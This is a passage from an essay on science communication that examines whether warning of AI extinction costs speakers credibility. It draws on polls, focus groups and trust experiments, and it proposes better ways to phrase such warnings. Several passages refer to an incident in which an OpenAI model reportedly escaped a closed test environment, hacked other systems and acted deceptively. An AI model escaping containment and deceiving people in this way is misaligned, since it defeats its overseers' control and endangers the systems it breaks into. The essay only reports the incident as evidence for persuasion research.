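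The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because the AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its closed test environment, hacked into other systems and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that they no longer regarded the future dangers as implausible "fearmongering".

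That word is close to a judgement of alarmism, so this is the most relevant of the message tests. The result fits the earlier distinction between vouching for a claim and passing on evidence for it. Someone who suspects Altman of advertising his product has little reason to accept his opinion, but can still be alarmed by what one of his company's models did.

However, the comparison is loose, because different groups heard the two scripts and Engagious had made other changes. For the August script, for example, it added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the July claim that AI was making people dumber with a claim that AI was dehumanising them. Any of these changes could have helped. The July participants also supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaigner who only wanted support for those policies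 might not have needed to convince them of the danger.

An older survey recorded objections in people's own words. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The think tank Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes how the think tank then asked a new sample to explain their answers and sorted the comments of those who disagreed.

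| Reason for disagreeing in 2023 | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

Many comments objected to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics, though some of these respondents still thought AI needed careful monitoring. Very few attacked those who were worried, although one respondent thought they had watched too many science fiction films. None of the themes concerned the honesty or motives of the people behind the statement, perhaps because the question was about the statement and respondents had no particular reason to mention who had signed it.

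Some of these objections are now outdated. One person doubted the danger because Siri could not take dictation reliably, and others said AI could do only what people had programmed it to do. A new survey would probably find fewer people saying "not yet", and perhaps more suspecting that the warnings were a sales pitch.

### Why belief does not become a priority

People still commonly put other problems ahead of AI, even when they accept the danger. In *The Argument*'s poll, completed in early June 2026, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named it as one of their two most important issues. Jain reports that 25% of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

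These figures imply that about 2% of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two issues. AI was therefore a top-two issue for roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely and about 5% of everyone else. Both percentages are approximate because of rounding, but voters who expected AI to end humanity seem to have been hardly any more likely than others to treat it as a leading issue.

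A week later, by contrast, 84% of 1,007 likely voters polled for AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) agreed that the risk of losing control of AI was serious and that Congress should make sure someone addressed it. The two polls are compatible, because respondents can agree with a statement without ranking AI above other issues, whereas naming AI as a top issue means leaving out almost everything else. The institute's question also combined two claims, so voters who were unsure about the risk might have agreed because they wanted Congress to look into it.

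Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger remains theoretical for voters who do not see it in their own lives. They point out that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but did not oppose a ban in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers have already had the most contact with AI. If so, voters' priorities could change very quickly after a real disaster, and Yank-Jacobs worries that nothing less would change them.

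Other explanations are plausible. People may expect extinction to be a long way off, or they may think that neither they nor their government could do anything about it, a belief that research on fear appeals suggests would discourage action. Some may not hold the belief in extinction very firmly. In AI Impacts' survey, people gave substantially lower estimates when they chose from ranges on buttons than when they used a slider or typed a number, which suggests that some had no settled opinion.

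Someone could believe everything in Soares's talk and still vote based on housing costs, so a low priority does not show that voters think the speakers are alarmist.

### Did anyone measure trust in the speaker?

The table shows what each test measured. The first six rows are tests of messages and the last is a survey of objections.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Outcomes | Trust in the speaker |
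|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 | People who read no headlines or different ones | Ratings of existential risks, immediate harms and benefits; support for a petition and AI policies in some experiments | No |
| Hou and colleagues, "Doomsday" packet | 97 | The same people beforehand | AI's effect on society, safety testing, loss of control, jobs, responsibility for harm | No |
| AI Impacts | About 570 | The same people beforehand; a dummy argument | Chance of extinction or disempowerment; how compelling the argument was | No |
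| Kestin and Soares | 89 | The same people beforehand | Chance of extinction or disempowerment, confidence in the estimate, global priority | No |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 | Messages on other themes | Which message would most encourage action | No |
| Engagious | Conservative and liberal focus groups | An earlier script | Reactions to each argument, support for policies | No, though participants reacted to warnings by named executives |
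| Rethink Priorities | People who disagreed with the 2023 statement | None | Reasons for disagreeing | Only if they mentioned it |

The Existential Risk Observatory's second study, of 350 Americans in April 2023, came closest to measuring trust. *AI X-risk in the news* reports that participants were asked whether they trusted the outlet that had published the item they were given. More than 80% had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, compared with about 58% for Fox News, and the Fox items raised awareness least. The researchers used trust to explain why some warnings worked better than others, but did not examine whether publishing a warning changed trust in the outlet. Each group saw a different item, so the Fox items may simply have been less persuasive.

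Researchers often leave out the speaker on purpose. For the Institute for Family Studies, an American research group, Toscano and Stone (2026) tested statements about AI by Pope Leo, Altman, the investor Marc Andreessen, David Sacks and the Republican senator Josh Hawley in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*. They removed the names so that people's opinions of the speakers would not affect their opinions of the statements. This makes sense for comparing messages, but a study of alarmism needs the names because it is about trust in the speaker. None of the statements warned of extinction.

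### The experiment that would measure it

A suitable experiment would need an AI researcher whom few participants have heard of to give three versions of a talk, all describing the same technology and evidence. In the first she would warn that AI could kill everyone, in the second that it could cause a serious but limited disaster, such as long power cuts, and in the third she would give no warning. The third version is essential because a control group that saw nothing, like the one in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, could not rate the speaker.

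Afterwards, participants would rate her competence, honesty and goodwill separately and say how far she had overstated or understated the danger. They would also estimate the danger themselves, say how afraid they were and which policies they supported, and decide how much of a small bonus to donate. They would then judge a claim she made about something unrelated, such as the safety of a food additive. A lower rating for that claim after the extinction talk would show that the talk had reduced trust in her on other subjects too.

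The researchers should also ask participants about the danger a week before the talk. If real listeners reason like the one in the earlier updating example, people who had thought extinction very unlikely should lose the most trust in the researcher who gives the extinction talk. If people who already expected extinction lost as much trust in her, the cause would more likely be something else, such as a dislike of being frightened.

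A randomly chosen half of each audience could also hear about a documented incident like the one in the Engagious script. If everything else stayed the same, comparing the two halves would show whether a concrete example protects trust in the speaker as well as making the danger more plausible.

The study would be a manageable size. A rough calculation suggests that researchers would need about 1,600 people per version, or 4,800 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference in trust of 0.1 standard deviations. Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment had the same total. Detecting a difference of that size between sceptics' and believers' reactions would take about four times as many people. The researchers could then show some participants a new warning from the same speaker every month to learn whether her reputation recovers between warnings or gets a little worse each time.

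## How people who warn of AI extinction can speak

People who think AI could kill everyone have to decide how to say so without knowing how much trust they will lose. Some argue for stating the belief plainly, while others would rather talk about dangers that more listeners already accept. Research on protest movements and uncertain forecasts offers some guidance, though almost none of it concerns AI.

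### The case for frankness

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose president, Nate Soares, gave the Harvard talk, wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. People had often told its communications manager that the institute should be more diplomatic and protect its credibility by not seeming weird. MIRI (2024) rejects that advice in its strategy statement. It argues that many other organisations already offer a milder message, often while their staff privately agree with MIRI, and that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. It also argues that no government would take so drastic a step without understanding that the alternative is death. MIRI accepts that it may be "discounted or uninvited in the short term" but expects to keep a reputation for straight talking.

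In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares also argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so a person who seems ashamed of fearing extinction teaches others to treat the fear as shameful. He describes a dinner with an elected official where he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest guest suggested that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that a greater worry was superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

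Soares's other evidence is the advance praise for the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But Soares acknowledges that most of the elected officials and people working in AI whom they approached declined to comment. No member of Congress who praised the book privately would do so in public. The endorsements show that some serious people will publicly support a frank warning, but they are little evidence of how it affects listeners who find extinction implausible. In the earlier updating example, those listeners lost the most trust in the speaker.

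Not everyone who shares Soares's fear shares his confidence, and one objection is that speakers shouldn't treat a belief as obvious when their audience doesn't. A friend of his helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised the drafters to say openly that AI threatened extinction and to demand much stronger rules. After the governor vetoed the milder bill, the friend concluded that it had still been slightly too controversial, but Soares concluded that it had been too timid, because politicians took it for ordinary business regulation. He thinks people who say everyone may die sound suspicious when they ask for annual reports.

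In a footnote, Soares says that by courage he means the content of a warning, not its tone, and that arrogance and overconfidence can cause a backlash. A speaker can therefore follow his advice and still sound modest. Much of the argument over "tone" is about whether to mention extinction at all.

### The case against talking about extinction

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, thinks warnings of AI extinction have done great harm. Two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation posts, Marcus (2026) argued in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that a decade of warnings had mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. He wrote that investors put in billions more each time someone said AI would kill everyone. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he also complains that "doomsday noise" drowned out calmer predictions.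 Marcus still considers some of AI's harms already serious and wants society to work much harder to prevent others.

Marcus's claim about investors needs evidence that the warnings attracted the money, since the companies' fast-growing sales and improving products would have attracted a lot of it anyway. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also found little support for the idea that extinction crowds out other concerns, at least for individual readers. Marcus makes a stronger point when he complains that people who predict extinction rarely explain how a superintelligent machine with hostile aims would manage to kill every human. Coxon had not explained this, and listeners who are given no mechanism can only decide whether to trust the speaker.

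Soares and Marcus disagree more about the danger than about how to communicate it. Marcus considers extinction by 2030 a fantasy, and anyone who believes that will think warning of it wastes credibility. Soares's disagreement with his friend is more useful for judging strategy, because both take the danger seriously.

People who warn of AI extinction also worry about crying wolf. If dangerous AI takes another 20 or 30 years, the warnings of the 2020s may look foolish by the time they matter. One reply is that AI will keep doing impressive things in the meantime, so few people will hold a ten-year-old warning against those who gave it. Research on weather alerts also suggests that people often forgive false alarms. The reply seems reasonable for a warning without a date, but it is a weaker defence of someone who predicted catastrophe by the end of the decade.

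### Do extreme voices hurt moderate ones?

Frank speakers might make moderate ones look reasonable by comparison, or they might make the whole cause look unreasonable. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested both possibilities with 2,772 people in two experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about one activist group, and then all read the same description of a second, moderate group.

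The researchers varied the first group's demands separately from its methods. In the climate experiment, the group demanded either a phase-out of fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or an end to all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

A radical group's destructive methods raised average support for the moderate group from 69.3 to 73.2, or about 0.14 standard deviations, because the moderates seemed less radical by contrast. Radical demands had no clear effect on support for the moderate climate group, with a rough calculation from the published averages giving a range from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 3.

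MIRI makes radical demands but uses peaceful methods, mainly books, interviews and articles. On this evidence, its bluntness should neither help nor harm moderate groups much, but would mostly reduce support for MIRI itself. In the animal rights experiment, support was about 1.1 standard deviations lower for a group that wanted to end all use of animals for food than for a group that wanted better conditions on farms.

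However, participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which Simpson and colleagues say may have strengthened the contrast between them. They also point out that opponents may persuade the public that radicals and moderates are one group, as critics of AI warnings do when they call everyone a "doomer". The experiments measured support, not credibility, and neither group predicted the end of humanity. A group with an extreme forecast might affect its allies differently from one with an extreme demand.

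### Stating uncertainty

The best-tested proposal for protecting credibility is to say how uncertain a forecast is. Lauren Howe and colleagues tested this in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists’ predictions* (2019) by showing 1,174 Americans a prediction about sea level. One group read only that the sea would rise about 4 feet in a century. A second group also read that it could rise as much as 7 feet, and a third read both of those figures and a best case of 1 foot.

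Adding both the best and worst cases to a prediction increased the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points, according to Stanford University's *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019). Adding only the worst case did not increase trust. This matters for warnings about AI, which often give the worst case without the best.

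The researchers also told half of the participants that storm surges could make the damage worse in unpredictable ways. With this addition, the share with high trust was 4.9 percentage points lower than among people who had read only the single estimate. Admitting a limited range of error seems to have made the scientists more credible, but not when they also admitted that nobody could measure the full effects.

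LeClerc found a smaller gain in trust in an experiment with 784 readers of a weather blog. Some read that temperatures would rise by 3°F, and others also read that there was a 90% chance of a rise between 2°F and 4°F. Adding the range increased trust in the estimate from 3.62 to 3.82 on a six-point scale. But 93% of these readers already expected warming, so the result may not apply to sceptics.

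Larger studies suggest that a numerical range does little harm to trust but doesn't reliably increase it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. Most of the figures described the present, such as unemployment or migration. Across the online experiments, a numerical range barely changed trust in the source (−0.03 standard deviations), while a vague statement that the true figure could be higher or lower reduced it by 0.21 standard deviations. On the BBC website, adding a range had no detectable effect on trust in the statisticians or the journalist.

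In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested how 2,309 people in the UK responded to estimates of current and future COVID-19 deaths, and again found that giving the estimates as ranges did little harm to trust. But they also cite an earlier study in which giving predicted COVID-19 deaths as a range lowered trust in scientists.

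The main benefit of admitting uncertainty may come later, when new evidence contradicts the speaker. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022), 328 people in the UK imagined a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. The representative either said confidently that it was 60% effective or said it was between 50% and 70% effective and explained that the data did not allow a more precise figure. The two groups trusted the representative equally at first. After both read that the vaccine had turned out to be about 40% effective, the group given the confident figure trusted the representative 0.34 standard deviations less than the other group did.

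The cautious speaker kept more trust even though the true figure was outside the range too. The cautious announcement differed in other ways, such as saying that the vaccine would "hopefully" reduce infections, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

None of these studies involved a figure like a 20% chance of human extinction. Listeners may reasonably give a range for extinction less weight than a range for sea level, because it comes largely from judgement rather than from measurements and physical models. An honest speaker also has to accept that a number can reduce concern when it is lower than the audience expected, as may have happened in the AI Impacts survey.

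### Small predictions that people can check

Rode and Fischbeck argue that people can only ever see an apocalyptic forecast fail. If so, the obvious way for speakers to build a track record is to predict smaller events that should happen first. Suppose the listener in the updating example has heard a warning and is now only 25% sure that the speaker is careful. The speaker then makes a prediction about AI for the coming year, of a kind that careful speakers get right 80% of the time and alarmists 40%.

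One correct prediction raises her trust to 40%, and three in a row raise it to about 73%, slightly above where it began. If the first prediction is wrong, her trust falls to 10%. The predictions must be difficult enough for an alarmist to get wrong. Predicting that AI will improve next year would barely raise her trust, because nearly everyone would get that right.

MIRI's critics have asked for predictions of this kind. In the comments on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, one reader objected to Yudkowsky's view that the end point of AI development is easier to predict than the steps towards it. Another replied that scientists can predict the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather two months from now. The comparison is fair, but climate scientists also make projections for the decades in between, which people can compare with measurements. If AI researchers cannot predict any intermediate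 step, they may still be right about the end point, but the public will have little evidence of their skill at forecasting.

Giving dates is also risky. A participant in *Enough about AI timelines*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that forecasts of when dangerous AI will arrive cause panic and lead people to quibble over the forecast instead of considering the evidence. A speaker can avoid some of this by giving dates for modest, observable events and leaving the date of the catastrophe vague, if she really is that uncertain. A run of correct predictions would show that she understands AI systems, but not that they will kill everyone.

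### Saying what would change one's mind

A related proposal is for speakers to say in advance what evidence would make them less worried. This seems sensible, since someone who would give the same warning regardless of the evidence cannot easily name any. Like giving up equity, it signals sincerity because the speaker stands to lose something, although the loss comes only if the evidence appears and someone remembers the promise.

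Soares's essay shows, perhaps unintentionally, why it would help to agree beforehand on what a bad sign would look like. He and his friend each took the veto of SB 1047 as support for what they already thought, and Soares admits that it could not settle their disagreement. When Senator Ted Cruz asked Elon Musk on a podcast how real the prospect of killer robots was, some of Soares's friends thought Cruz's dismissive manner was a bad sign. Soares thought the exchange was a good sign, because the senator was at least considering the danger. If they had agreed on the signs beforehand, one side might have had to change its mind.

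No experiment seems to have tested whether such a promise increases trust. The nearest evidence is research by Flemming and colleagues, described in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*. When articles about scientific findings seemed more tentative, they also tended to seem less credible, but a message explaining why tentative results are acceptable could remove this link. A speaker who says her estimate may change could likewise explain that revising it in response to evidence is normal.

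### Naming an action that fits the danger

Fear appeals persuade people more when they recommend an action that works, though most of that evidence comes from health campaigns. Recommending an action also seems unlikely to do much harm to the speaker's credibility. In a randomised trial reported in *Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings*, some participants read a scientist's post that only described a study's findings, and others read one that also said what people should do. The scientist's average credibility rating was 4.87 without the recommendation and 4.96 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An unpopular recommendation might lower credibility, as the nuclear power post did in Kotcher's study.

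A popular recommendation may seem too small for a threat of extinction. Soares's complaint about annual reports is plausible, because listeners can judge how worried people are by what they ask for. But demanding a stop to all advanced AI development may reduce support for the speaker, if the radical groups in Simpson and colleagues' experiments are a guide. MIRI itself suggests an intermediate step, in which governments and companies build an "off-switch", meaning the rules, controls and procedures they would need to halt dangerous AI development if they later chose to. This suits a danger that may be enormous but is uncertain, and people who disagree about its size could support it. Nobody seems to have tested whether a proportionate remedy makes a speaker more credible.

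### Being effective and being honest

In 1989 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider told the magazine *Discover* that scientists who speak in public face a "double ethical bind". They owe people the whole truth, including every doubt and caveat, but they also want to prevent harm and need public support to do it, which tempts them to offer frightening scenarios and say little about their doubts. He said each scientist had to find a balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both." Critics who quoted him as an advocate of exaggeration often left out the last sentence.

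Schneider described a temptation to overstate. People who think AI is likely to kill everyone may instead be tempted to understate, because a smaller danger is easier to believe. In a post that Marcus reproduces, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but choose sensible-sounding words for the press. Soares's critics say he avoids the choice between honesty and influence by claiming that honesty is also the most effective policy. His evidence does not establish that, which leaves open what a speaker should do if being frank reduces her influence.

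Understating the risk might save many lives if, for example, a speaker who believes the chance of extinction is 60% could get a useful law passed by saying it is 10%. But she would need to be confident that the lie would work and that the law would be strong enough, and a public that thinks the danger is small may accept a law that is too weak. She would also be deciding for other people how much risk they should think they face.

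Understating the risk can also mislead people about what experts believe. If experts who privately put the chance of extinction at 60% say 10%, a legislator who asks ten experts will underestimate how worried they are, and any expert who answers honestly will look like a crank. If an expert is later found to have understated her estimate, listeners will have good reason to doubt her other claims, just as participants in Barnes and colleagues' experiments doubted the claims of a scientist who had fabricated data.

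A speaker can still choose what to talk about. She may spend an interview on cyberattacks because she thinks they matter and the audience is ready to discuss them, as long as she answers truthfully when someone asks about extinction. She can also give her own estimate without presenting it as the only reasonable one, for example by saying that she thinks the chance of extinction is 60% but that many researchers give much lower figures. If their disagreement makes her less sure, she can honestly lower her estimate. But she must not give a number she doesn't believe, or choose vague words so that listeners will think she is less worried than she is.

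### A warning rewritten

Here is an invented warning in a familiar style:

> AI is going to kill us all by 2030. The people building it know this, and nobody is doing anything to stop them.

Suppose the speaker actually thinks the chance is about 20% over the next two decades. She could say this instead:

> I think there is about a 20% chance that AI kills everyone within 20 years, though it could be as low as 5% or as high as 40%. These figures are my judgement, and many researchers give lower ones. One of OpenAI's models has escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into other systems. I expect another company to report a similar escape by the end of next year. If outside testers look hard for such escapes for two years and find none, I will lower my estimate. I hope you will ask your representative to support a law requiring AI companies to show independent inspectors that they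 can shut down a dangerous model.

| Change | Basis | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A best guess with low and high figures | Evidence from other subjects | Ranges rarely reduce trust in the speaker and may protect it if later evidence contradicts her |
| "My judgement, not a measurement" | Judgement | It is honest, though the storm surge result suggests it could cost some trust |
| 20 years instead of 2030 | Judgement | It matches what she believes |
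| The escaped model instead of what insiders "know" | Weak evidence on AI | A similar change seemed to help in Engagious' focus groups |
| A prediction for next year | Judgement | It gives listeners something to check |
| A result that would lower her estimate | Judgement | It shows that she would not give the same warning whatever happened |
| A specific law | Evidence, mostly from health | It gives listeners a way to act on the warning |
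| No claim that "nobody is doing anything" | Judgement | The claim is false, since many people work on AI safety |

The numbers are this invented speaker's estimates. Someone who believes the chance is 90% would understate the danger by using them, and should give his own figure and explain how he reached it.

The new version is also about five times as long as the original, and a journalist with room for one quotation will not use all of it. Schneider advised scientists to look for short phrases that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to put the full argument in longer articles and books. For this speaker, that means putting the 20% figure in the same sentence as the deaths, where an editor would find it harder to cut.
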